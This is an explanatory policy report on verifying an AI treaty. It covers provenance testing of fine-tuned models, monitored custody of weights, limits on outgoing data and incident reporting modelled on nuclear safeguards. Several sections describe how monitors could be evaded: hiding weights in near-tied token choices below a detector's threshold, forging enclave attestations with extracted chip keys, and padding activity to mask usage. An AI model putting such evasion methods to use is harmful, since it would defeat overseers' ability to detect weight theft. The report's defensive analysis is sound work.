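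Reinforcement learning would take much longer. The run of 2.6 × 10²² FLOP estimated earlier would occupy the same cluster for 95 days if the chips ran at 20% of peak speed, or 380 days if they ran at 5%. That would give the ministry a good reason to use a larger cluster, which it would have to register.

MIRI has since added a memory limit to its definition. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that a state could have spread a frontier training run over thousands of groups of chips linked by the internet, each too small to require registration. The treaty already banned this, but an inspector who found one group might not have been able to show that it belonged to a larger network. Under the new definition, a group must also be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.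 According to MIRI, the change nearly doubles the cost of such a scheme and requires five times as many groups.

The memory limit matters most for older chips, which have a lot of memory for their speed. An A100 can have as much memory as an H100 but is only about a third as fast. Under the original definition, a state could have kept 50 A100s in an unregistered cluster, and their 4,000 gigabytes of memory would have been enough to fully fine-tune the example model. The new limit allows only 16 A100s. MIRI made the change to stop distributed training, but it also prevents the ministry from fully fine-tuning the model this way on an unregistered cluster. It does not affect low-rank adaptation.

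Heavy use of the adapted model would be harder to keep off the register than the training. On the assumptions used earlier, processing a billion tokens a day would need 23 to 94 H100s running around the clock, so the cluster would exceed MIRI's limit.

### Undeclared and classified sites

Sensors and taps are useful only where the agency knows there is something to monitor. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking samples of AI chips from the factory to their destruction, so that large numbers can't disappear into a secret cluster, but they accept that users of small numbers of chips might be exempt. Satellite images can help find a large data centre, but two servers would fit in an ordinary office building.

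To detect a small hidden site, inspectors would have to rely mainly on human sources. MIRI expects whistleblowers to expose an illegal training network because it would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. Baker and colleagues note that 287 people are listed as contributors to GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft. But the ministry's run might need only a handful of engineers, all with security clearances. Talking to foreign inspectors would be illegal unless the treaty protected them, and even then they might see it as betraying their country.

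More people would know about the adapted model once analysts started using it every day, so leaks about its use are more likely than leaks about the training run. An American defence official revealed to MIT Technology Review that the Pentagon planned to train models on classified data.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the cooperation of the state they are monitoring. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. However, other states may be unable to check the evidence, because the agency that collected it wants to protect its sources. States with weaker agencies could instead rely on rivalry, trusting the United States and China to report on each other.

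At a classified site that the state has declared, the agency knows where the chips are, but the state may refuse to install taps on a network that carries secrets. A power meter outside the building would be easier to accept because it records no text. It could show that a small cluster was training a model when the state had declared only inference, but not which model it was or whether the training had a military purpose.

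### Comparing the weights of two models

Once inspectors have found a suspect model, they need to know whether it came from a declared one. They can identify an exact copy by comparing hashes of the two files. Fine-tuning changes the hash completely, even if it changes each weight only slightly, so to identify a fine-tuned copy they have to compare the weights themselves.

After a short fine-tuning run, a model's weights still contain strong evidence of where they came from. Inspectors could compare two tables of 268 million weights, the size used in the earlier example of low-rank adaptation. If two developers trained them separately from different random numbers, the correlation between the tables would typically be close to zero, and chance alone would produce about 0.00006. If one table were a copy of the other, with each weight shifted by fine-tuning by about a tenth of its typical size,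 the correlation would be about 0.995.

A statistical independence test turns this comparison into a probability. Each layer of a model contains many units with their own weights, and models trained separately don't share a common order for these units. The tester measures how similar the two models are with their units in the actual order, then repeats the measurement after each of 9,999 shuffles of one model's units. Two independently trained models have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being more similar in the actual order than in every shuffle. The software that stores a model can also reorder its units without affecting what the model does, so a good test has to match similar units before comparing them.

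A match shows that two models share an ancestor, but not which model came first. Two developers who started from the same version of Llama would get a match without having used each other's models. A match would be more informative for the example model, because only the company and the state have its weights. The test is also less useful when a developer has changed the model's design or retrained it extensively.

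Low-rank adaptation leaves the main model file unchanged and stores the correction in a small second file. If inspectors can see both files, they can very easily compare the adapted model with the declared one, because the main file matches the declared model exactly and the correction fits only a model of the same design. If they receive only the main file, they will find nothing wrong with it.

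### Comparing what two models write

Inspectors who can't see a model's weights may still be able to question the model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) relies on the observation that fine-tuning usually changes a model's behaviour only slightly. The tester sends the same varied prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated control models, then checks whether the suspect resembles the parent more closely than expected, using the controls as a baseline.

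The test should compare the suspect model's agreement with its possible parent to its agreement with control models, rather than use a fixed pass mark, because unrelated models often give the same answer to an easy prompt and heavily tuned models may differ a great deal from their parents. Suppose the suspect and the parent choose the same next word on 620 of 1,000 prompts, while the suspect and the closest control agree on 480. The gap is more than six times the typical sampling error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. If the suspect and the parent agreed on only 500, the gap would be smaller than the sampling error, and the test would be inconclusive; the suspect could still be derived from the parent.

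The choice of controls matters as much as the number of prompts. Two models may resemble each other because their developers used the same public data or teacher model. If no control shares that background, inspectors can mistake the resemblance for descent. Error rates also matter more as inspectors test more models. If a test wrongly linked 1% of unrelated models to a declared parent, screening 80,000 models would produce about 800 false matches. The method is therefore safer for checking a model that inspectors already have reason to suspect.

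Behavioural fingerprints are a narrower version of the same idea. The developer chooses unusual prompts that its model answers distinctively, or trains the model to answer them that way, and inspectors check whether the suspect model gives the same answers. Further training may weaken these answers, and the ministry's own developers might know which prompts to expect.

### Looking for traces of a teacher

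Comparing weights won't link a distilled student to its teacher. DeepSeek, for example, made some of R1's students by training Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's answers. An inspector comparing weights would trace those students to Qwen, although their reasoning examples came from R1.

Inspectors could look for patterns from the teacher model in the student model's outputs, such as unusual phrases, repeated mistakes or a particular way of setting out calculations. This is weaker evidence than shared weights, because the student may have learned the same patterns from teacher-generated text on the web or from another student model. Training on several teachers may also mix their patterns. If the teacher only scored the student's outputs, there may be no copied text to find.

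A provider could make the link clearer by adding a faint statistical pattern to its model's answers and testing whether models trained on those answers reproduce it. But the ministry runs the example model itself, so a pattern that the provider's software adds to outgoing text wouldn't appear in the answers from the ministry's copy. The developer would have to train the pattern into the weights before handing them over, and its own government could ask it not to.

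### Getting access to the suspect model

All of these tests require someone to run the suspect model, read its weights or at least collect its answers. A state that has hidden a model won't allow any of this. One that has declared a military version might allow a test in a sealed facility, if inspectors learned nothing except whether the model passed. Baker and colleagues describe such an arrangement, in which both sides would guard the computers and only a small, agreed amount of information could leave. Inspectors would still have to trust that the state had brought the model it actually used, which is easier if the weights stay in a few monitored places.

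Proof of ancestry also doesn't show what a model is for, since a hospital's fine-tuned copy would match the declared model as well as the ministry's would. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could restrict military models by limiting what data developers train them on. To check compliance, inspectors would have to test the training data, which for the ministry's model means the intelligence reports themselves.

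## Could declared weights be kept under monitored custody?

If a state kept a declared model's weights at a few monitored sites, inspectors could learn when someone copied or changed them. Most of the necessary technology exists at least as a prototype, but nobody has shown that it would work if the state that owns the sites tried to defeat it. Custody also can't control copies made before it began or weights that a developer has published.

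The case for custody is that rules about how people use a model are hard to verify. Inspectors would have to know about every running copy and confirm that each one has the required oversight. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider this difficult and think the most promising approach is to keep the weights in a small number of monitored places, secured against the developer and the host country as well as outsiders. They estimated in November 2024 that developing a way to confine weights to the data centre that trained them would take one to five years.

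### How custody would work

Suppose that the state agrees to keep the example model at two sites. A custody system could combine six measures:

1. **Registration.** The operator calculates a hash of the weights file and gives it to the agency. Inspectors re-run part of the declared training to check that the registered file came from it.
2. **Encryption.** The operator encrypts the file. The state and the agency each hold part of the key, so neither can unlock the weights alone.
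3. **Attestation.** Before a chip receives the key, it sends a signed statement of which software and weights it will run. The key goes only to approved software in an enclave, a closed computing environment from which users can't readily copy the weights.
4. **A limit on outgoing data.** Hardware at the edge of the site restricts how much data can leave each second.
5. **Shared approval.** Nobody can load, copy or modify the weights without the agreement of several people.
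6. **Logging.** The site signs a record of every load, copy and modification, with the time and the hashes of the files involved.

To move the weights to the other site, the state could carry them on an encrypted drive, and the agency would release its part of the key only after the drive arrived.

The register has to cover the software that runs a model as well as its weights. According to rud.is (2026), a cybersecurity blog, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 comes with software filters that block more requests. The two weights files would therefore have the same hash. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the enclave also hash the code that runs the model, which would distinguish the two products.

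### Registering a fine-tuned version

If the ministry fine-tunes the model at one of the sites, it could register the result as a "child" of the declared model. It would give the agency hashes of both models, the training data and the training code. This would commit the ministry to those files without disclosing them.

The agency would then have to check that this data and code turned the parent into the child. Scher and Thiergart propose the same kind of partial re-run. The ministry would load its intelligence reports into jointly secured computers, and inspectors would learn only whether the result matched. The ministry's run is small enough that forty H100s could repeat all of it in about four hours. For the reinforcement learning run of 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, the agency would probably check only a sample. If the ministry had falsified a tenth of the training steps, ten random checks would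 have about a 65% chance of finding at least one false step.

Repeated training runs can differ in the last digits of some weights, so their hashes may not match. The ministry would need software that gives identical results each time, or inspectors would have to accept small differences between the two sets of weights. For low-rank adaptation, the register would list the hashes of the parent model and the small correction file.

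The agency would learn when the ministry modified the model and how much training it did, but not that the training data consisted of intelligence reports.

### What a limit on outgoing data achieves

The time needed to send a model out of a site is its size in bits divided by the permitted speed. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so at one gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second:

(8 × 10¹²) ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

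| Limit on outgoing data | One-terabyte model | Example model (400 gigabytes) | One-gigabyte correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 53 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 37 days | 2.2 hours |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 1 year | 22 hours |

The ministry could work under a strict limit. Suppose it processes a billion tokens a day, and 100 million of them are in replies, at four bytes per token. The replies total 400 megabytes a day, an average of 37 kilobits per second. Even the lowest limit in the table allows that, although some replies would have to wait at busy times.

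At a commercial site, by contrast, the replies would take up 6.4 gigabits per second, based on the 200 million tokens a second that Cankaya and colleagues assumed for a site with 100,000 chips. A limit high enough to let them through would also let a one-terabyte model out in about 21 minutes. The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for a study of how to protect weights, and they disagreed sharply about such limits, perhaps partly for this reason. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

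A limit on outgoing network traffic offers little protection for a low-rank correction, which is small enough to be sent out within a day. A thief could use the correction only with a copy of the parent model, but the ministry might already have one elsewhere. The limit also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive, so guards would have to search people and equipment.

### Weights hidden in ordinary replies

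Someone who controls the computers at a site could hide weights in the model's replies by encoding them in the choice between plausible next words. The text would still read normally.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect stolen weights hidden in a model's responses. Software normally chooses each token using random numbers generated from a starting value, called a seed, so a trusted computer that repeats the request with the same seed should choose the same token. On one model with 30 billion parameters, the detector limited a thief to less than 0.5% of the responses' capacity to carry hidden data. In the paper's example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

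Small differences in how chips round numbers complicate the comparison. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested four models and found that 41% to 87% of honest replies contained at least one token that changed when they repeated the request. An inspector who raised an alarm at every difference would soon have too many alarms to investigate.

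Their method therefore combines evidence from many replies. It gives most weight to changed tokens where the model's choice was not close, because rounding rarely causes those. A running score rises when such changes are more common than in honest traffic, and an alarm sounds when the score reaches 200 times its starting value. The chance of ever having a false alarm stays below 1%, as long as the model, its software and the mix of requests remain the same as when the researchers measured honest traffic.

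The method typically caught thieves who didn't know the seed after 6 to 14 replies. A thief who knew the seed could hide data only where two tokens were nearly tied. On one model, the method always caught such a thief sending 0.026 bits per token, usually after about 85 replies. On another, it never caught a thief sending 0.030 bits per token within the test's 250 replies.

At that undetected rate, the ministry's 100 million tokens of replies a day would carry less than 400 kilobytes of hidden data, so smuggling out the example model would take thousands of years. If every reply from the large commercial site carried hidden data at the same rate, it could take about six days. Secret custody violations are therefore much harder to rule out at a busy commercial site than at a small military one.

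This research assumes that the owner of the weights is honest and that a thief has taken over some of the owner's computers. Under a treaty, the owner's government may be the thief, and it could know the seeds. So the two sides would have to control the trusted computers jointly and might have to generate the seeds together.

Companies are beginning to use related methods. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype to check whether replies in its live service came from a specific set of weights. It also said it had begun signing all its internal token traffic, which had already exposed one harmless fault. The company has published no error rates for the prototype, and it built the system to protect its own models rather than to prove anything to a foreign government.

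### How well laboratories protect weights now

RAND defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that a system can probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Examples of measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | – |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Keep all copies on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Require several people's approval; make the access software resistant to copying |
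| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Limit output in hardware; use enclaves; build four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Isolate the network completely; supervise everyone's access; build eight independent layers |

RAND concluded in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. This is awkward for a treaty because those agencies may themselves want an undeclared copy.

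Outside accounts put the laboratories well below that level. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates frontier companies' security at roughly SL3, which isn't designed to stop states. AI Lab Watch, a critical blog, said OpenAI's stated plans sounded like SL2 or slightly better. It also said that Google DeepMind recommends SL2 to SL4 for its own models, depending on their abilities, but gives no details that would make the plans credible. These judgements are based largely on public documents, and companies have good reason to keep their defences secret.

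Anthropic's own security standard, ASL-3, has similar limits. It aims to protect weights against most attackers, but excludes insiders working for a state and state programmes that specifically target the company. Anthropic expected the standard to require 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go further. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, they name SL4 and call for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

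Anthropic's internal monitoring is also incomplete. Rud.is's review of the company's August 2026 risk report notes that after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors used a flaw to reach several models they weren't supposed to use, including Mythos Preview. Nobody took any weights, but the case shows that people can misuse a model while its weights stay in place, so a custody log has to record use as well as copying.

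The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants that is drafting a standard for stronger protection, SL5. One of the group's leaders said in a talk, *Security* (2025), that the aim was to give American laboratories the option of SL5 within three years. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years. By October, it had run prototypes and planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon, but it had not focused on physical security to match.

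### Weaknesses of enclaves

Confidential computing uses enclaves on AI chips to keep weights encrypted except while the chip is working on them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next important step in protecting weights, but it wasn't ready for routine use in mid-2024.

The system depends on a secret signing key inside each chip. If the state extracted that key, it could forge an attestation, receive the decryption key for the weights on an ordinary computer and copy the weights. Scher and Thiergart identify the theft of chips' keys as the main security problem in a related scheme for tracking chips' locations. A state can take its own chips to a laboratory and work on them for months, whereas a criminal has to attack an enclave remotely or break into the building.

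States may also distrust the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with features built into chips. China would have reason to suspect that an American chip company had given the US government secret access, and the United States would have reason to suspect the same of Chinese chips. If current chips have flaws that engineers can't repair, Scher and Thiergart expect that secure replacements could take several years. Inspectors, cameras and guards could partly replace these features in the meantime, but they need more access to the site than the chip features do.

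### What armed forces would object to

**Logs can reveal military operations.** If the ministry's use rose from one billion to five billion tokens a day, foreign inspectors might guess that it was preparing an operation. Several new versions of the model in one week could suggest the same, even without a description of their purpose. Any description of a version's language or skills would reveal more.

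The site could seal its logs and give the agency only a hash of each day's log, so the state couldn't rewrite the log later. Inspectors could open selected entries after an agreed delay, such as six months. But the ministry could fine-tune a model overnight and use it for an entire operation before anyone read the entry.

The ministry could also hide changes in activity by running meaningless work on quiet days. To conceal a fivefold rise, it would need enough chips for the busiest day and have to keep them running constantly. Under the earlier assumptions, that means 115 to 470 H100s instead of 23 to 94.

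**Classified networks exclude foreign equipment.** A military security officer would reasonably treat a foreign agency's device as a possible means of spying. Baker and colleagues propose devices that both sides have vetted. Each side could examine the designs and take apart a random sample of the finished devices. However, Baker and colleagues think more research is needed on how to check that a finished chip matches its published design.

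Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors can enter without seeing anything else. The ministry would then have to send secret reports to a building that foreigners visit and whose location its enemies know. Following the recommendation would also rule out some existing arrangements in which commercial models run on the armed forces' own classified networks.

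**Forces need copies near the fighting.** A ship or field headquarters may lose its connection to a distant data centre, and the example model would fit on one server with eight H100s. The armed forces could carry declared copies in sealed servers whose keys expire unless the agency renews them, perhaps every 30 days. Each server would give a state another chance to extract the weights, and an enemy might capture one. Commanders are also unlikely to rely on a system that stops working when an enemy jams its connection or a foreign agency refuses to renew a key.

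Scher and Thiergart mention a more speculative arrangement, in which a monitored data centre performs a small part of the calculation for every token, so that nobody could use a copy of the model undetected. But if each exchange with the centre took 50 milliseconds, the model could generate a single reply at no more than 20 tokens a second, and it would stop without a connection. The holder of a copy might also be able to recreate the missing part of the calculation.

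**Inspectors might need to visit undeclared sites.** A treaty could allow challenge inspections, which the agency can demand at short notice wherever it suspects a violation, such as an undeclared copy. A state would worry that rivals might use false suspicions to get into its bases. It could restrict inspectors to the computers and cover everything else, but a 400-gigabyte file fits on a pocket-sized drive that could be hidden among the covered items. If the copy is encrypted, the ministry can make it unreadable in moments by destroying the key. Challenge inspections are therefore more likely to find an undeclared cluster of chips than an undeclared copy.

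These answers work best for a ministry that runs its model at one fixed site, with moderate and predictable use. They work least well for armed forces in a war, when the reasons to hide or move a model are strongest.

### Copies that custody can't reach

A treaty could support stronger claims about new models than about older ones. If the example model existed before the treaty, the ministry could have copied it before registration, and nothing at the monitored sites would reveal the copy. For new models, the state could put the safeguards in place before training starts, so that the weights never exist outside them.

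Custody of weights also leaves uncontrolled the knowledge of how to build models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that this knowledge exists in code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can be shared in a short conversation. Engineers who worked on the declared model could use what they know to build another for the ministry, although they would still need data and computing power.

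Nobody can recall weights that a developer has released openly. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies once a model is public. The developer can remove its download page, and a treaty can ban future releases, but neither removes existing copies.

The ministry could therefore avoid custody by starting from a public model, if one were good enough for its work. Only its training data and the modified version would be secret, and inspectors would have no monitored site where they could see the original model being copied. A state could also remove its own declared model from custody by publishing it, though rivals would get the model too. Negotiators would have to decide whether to allow this. Allowing it would make custody easy to avoid, but a ban on open release would end a common way of sharing civilian models.

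## How should lost or stolen weights be reported?

A report of stolen weights has to start from signs that someone gained access or that data left a site, whereas nuclear inspectors can start from a mismatch between the records and the material on hand. Existing laws on AI incidents only partly cover weight theft, and the United States and China have not said whether their new incident channel covers it.

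### How nuclear accounts show a loss

The operator of a nuclear plant regularly measures all the material on site and compares the result with the books. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose that a small plant starts the year with 100.0 kilograms of plutonium, receives 60.0, ships 55.0 and measures 104.4 at the end:

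100.0 + 60.0 − 55.0 − 104.4 = 0.6 kilograms

Measurement error alone could explain the 0.6 kilograms. Each of the four figures comes from weighing and chemical analysis, and if each has a typical error of 0.3 kilograms, the errors combine to √(4 × 0.3²) = 0.6 kilograms. A plant that had lost no plutonium would get a result at least this far from zero about one year in three, and half of those results would be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium. Because of these errors, a MUF of exactly zero every year would be more suspicious than a result like this one.

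Nuclear material also gets stuck in pipes and filters. By 1994, about 70 kilograms of plutonium had collected inside the equipment of a Japanese fuel plant at Tokai. The operator later recovered most of it by cleaning the equipment.

Inspectors compare such gaps with the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors could easily detect a loss of 8 kilograms from the small plant's accounts. A large reprocessing plant might handle 8,000 kilograms a year, and the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1%, which is 80 kilograms or ten significant quantities. If inspectors accepted false alarms in 5% of years, they would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss from the annual accounts only if it reached about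 260 kilograms. They therefore also use cameras and seals, and draw up balances more often.

The IAEA also sets timeliness goals for inspectors to detect a diversion. The goal is one month for separated plutonium, which a state could turn into bomb parts within days or weeks, and three months for plutonium still in used fuel.

Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for comprehensive safeguards, a state must send a special report without delay if it believes it may have lost more nuclear material than an agreed limit. It must also do so if seals, walls or other barriers have unexpectedly changed so that someone could have removed material. The second requirement suits model weights much better because it applies even if nobody can show that anything is missing.

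### Why the books balance after a theft of weights

Suppose that a state has five authorised copies of the example model, makes three more, deletes two and shows inspectors the remaining six:

5 + 3 − 2 − 6 = 0

If a thief copies one of the six, the result is still zero, because the formula doesn't include the thief's copy. The count has no measurement error, so a non-zero result would be a serious warning, but it would mean only that an authorised copy had disappeared or that someone had kept bad records.

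An agency could instead count events that a theft is likely to cause. If the weights are encrypted and the agency holds part of the key, as in the custody system described earlier, each release of that part should match a logged loading of the model. If the agency released its part 214 times in a month but the site logged 212 loadings, someone would have to explain the two extra releases, even without evidence that the weights had left the site.

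Outgoing data can have a balance of its own:

unexplained data = data that left the site − logged replies − other approved traffic

The ministry sends out about 400 megabytes of replies a day. If inspectors can account for them to within 1%, at most 4 megabytes a day could leave unexplained. At that rate, it would take about 270 years to remove the 400-gigabyte model and 250 days to remove a one-gigabyte military correction. The commercial site with 100,000 chips sends out about 69 terabytes of replies a day, so the same 1% margin could let 690 gigabytes leave unexplained each day, more than the whole model. As with plutonium, accounting that works for a small site can fail to detect a serious loss at a large one. It also doesn't detect data carried out on a drive or hidden inside ordinary replies.

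A significant quantity for weights would be one usable copy, which can be smaller than the original file. Developers often store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, usually with a modest loss of quality. That shrinks the example model to about 100 gigabytes, which a thief could send over a one-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. No inspector could meet a timeliness goal based on how soon a thief could use the model. Prompt reporting would still help other states prepare and help investigators save evidence.

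### How past leaks came to light

In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama models to approved researchers. A week later, an anonymous user posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already downloaded the weights. Every approved researcher still had a copy, so an inventory would not have revealed the leak.

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and others noticed that it answered much like a model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an older model. In October 2022, hackers stole material from NovelAI, an American company that sells writing and image software. NovelAI confirmed a breach of its code repositories, and its image model soon circulated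 online.

In all three cases, the public learned of the leak because someone shared the weights. A foreign intelligence service would have good reason to keep them to itself. There is apparently no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights, but these leaks suggest that such a theft could easily remain unknown.

Companies don't always report break-ins they discover. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but didn't tell the public or the FBI, because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. A company may struggle to make that judgement alone.

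### Present duties to report

| Rule | Which thefts it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious security breaches involving a model with systemic risk, including exfiltration of its weights | 5 days for a first report |
| California's SB 53 | Unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
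| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Certain safety incidents at large developers | 72 hours |

The European code is the most useful of the three for weight theft, because it requires a company to report a theft even if no one has been hurt. After its first report to the Commission's AI Office, the company must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. But the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A theft of the ministry's version from its closed network would probably also go unreported, because of the AI Act's military exclusion.

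California's law leaves out the most likely case, in which a thief copies the weights and nobody is hurt, or nobody can link an injury to the theft. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 expressly listed theft, accidental release and escape of weights as reportable if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's wording and may have narrowed the duty to report.

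Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American statute or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report security incidents to the federal government, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026, commits them to find and fix security problems but sets no deadline for reporting them.

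All these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring may never have to report. The IAEA's timeliness goals instead cover how quickly a diversion of nuclear material should be detected, and an AI treaty would also need goals for detection.

### What a report would contain

The European code asks for the dates of an incident, the model involved, the chain of events, the harm, the company's response and an analysis of the cause. California asks for the date, a plain description, the reason why the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Neither expressly asks who may now have the weights. A treaty report could combine these items with the nuclear duty to report a broken barrier. The table shows how one might look for an invented theft of the example model:

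| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Declared model, with its registration number |
| Version | Original weights; hash attached; no military correction on the same server |
| How access occurred | Someone used an administrator's account to obtain the key twice without approval |
| What left | 110 gigabytes of unexplained traffic over nine days, enough for a compressed copy |
| Confidence | Access confirmed; copying likely; destination unknown |
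| Who may hold it | A contractor with access to the account; no evidence yet of a foreign state |
| Response | Keys replaced, server sealed, logs preserved for inspectors |

The report should state a confidence level for each claim. A company may be sure that an intruder reached a server but have little idea whether the intruder copied anything, and attributing the theft to a particular state usually takes much longer. If the company waited until it could answer every question, its report would arrive too late to be useful.

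The report should also identify which version of the weights was lost or stolen, because the theft of a military correction calls for a different response from the theft of the public product's weights. Copying a model through its answers would need a separate form, since no weights are taken and the number of queries matters more than file size.

A detailed report could help other attackers by describing a weakness the company has not yet fixed. The state could immediately send the agency a short notice with a hash of the full technical file, then let inspectors read the file after the repair, as with the sealed logs described earlier.

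### When the state has a reason to lie

A state could falsely report a theft to hide that its own armed forces copied the weights. For example, if monitored custody works and the logs show two unapproved key releases, the state could say that foreign hackers took the model when its defense ministry had copied it and was fine-tuning it on a closed network. A state whose copying left no trace wouldn't need this story, so false reports become more tempting as monitoring improves.

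In 1965, American officials found that a nuclear fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, couldn't account for more than 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Some CIA officials came to believe that Israel had received it. Ordinary processing losses could explain at least part of the gap, and later investigations never settled what happened. Investigators of a suspected weight theft wouldn't have a missing quantity to examine, because copying weights leaves the originals in place.

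A treaty could make a false report less useful by keeping the state's obligations for a model in force after it is reported stolen. The state would still have to declare any copy it later held, whoever had taken the original, and inspectors could compare a suspect military model with the version reported stolen. The treaty could also give the agency a right to inspect after a report. INFCIRC/153 already allows special inspections to verify the information in a state's special report.

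But inspections and penalties give states a reason not to report a loss. A security service may also have taken the copy itself, may have learned of a foreign theft through a spy whom a report would expose, or may want to watch the thieves without alerting them. One compromise would be to inspect the site but excuse the state from penalties for poor security if it reported promptly. That might persuade a government embarrassed by a real theft to report it, but not one whose own ministry has the copy.

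The agency could require companies to report to it directly as well as through their governments. A difference between the two accounts would be a reason to investigate. A government could still classify the incident and forbid the company to report it. The agency would then depend on whistleblowers or the intelligence services of other states.

### Sharing reports between states

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database collects reports of lost, stolen, smuggled or found nuclear and other radioactive material. About 145 states take part voluntarily. They reported roughly 4,400 incidents between 1993 and the end of 2024, of which about 350 were confirmed or likely cases of trafficking or malicious use. The IAEA groups cases with unclear intent separately, so a state can report a loss before it knows whether there was a crime.

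A similar database for weights could hold hashes and behavioural fingerprints of lost models. A state that found an unfamiliar model could use them to check whether someone had reported it stolen. Recovering stolen weights would achieve less than recovering stolen plutonium, because a seized drive may hold only one of many copies.

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel closer to a hotline. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After the summit that month, the White House announced another dialogue by November and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both plans (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*).

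InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that neither announcement specified when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share. War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence publication, points out that the arrangement has no means of verification or enforcement, and compares it with the voluntary measures that reduced the risk of accidental war between Washington and Moscow. Those two governments set up a hotline in 1963, agreed on nuclear risk reduction centres in 1987 and extended the centres' role to cyber incidents in 2013. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the American election. These precedents suggest that a channel can carry a useful warning between rivals who don't trust each other, but the receiving side has to judge for itself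 whether the warning is true.

Weight theft isn't among the triggers that experts suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

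Neither the American nor the Chinese government is well prepared to check such reports. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main American agency for testing AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. They write that China has broad power over its companies but divides oversight among several bodies, and that many of its best technical experts work at institutes that can't demand a company's internal records.

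By late November, the talks had produced little detail. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models and had agreed on a direct channel for alerts. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

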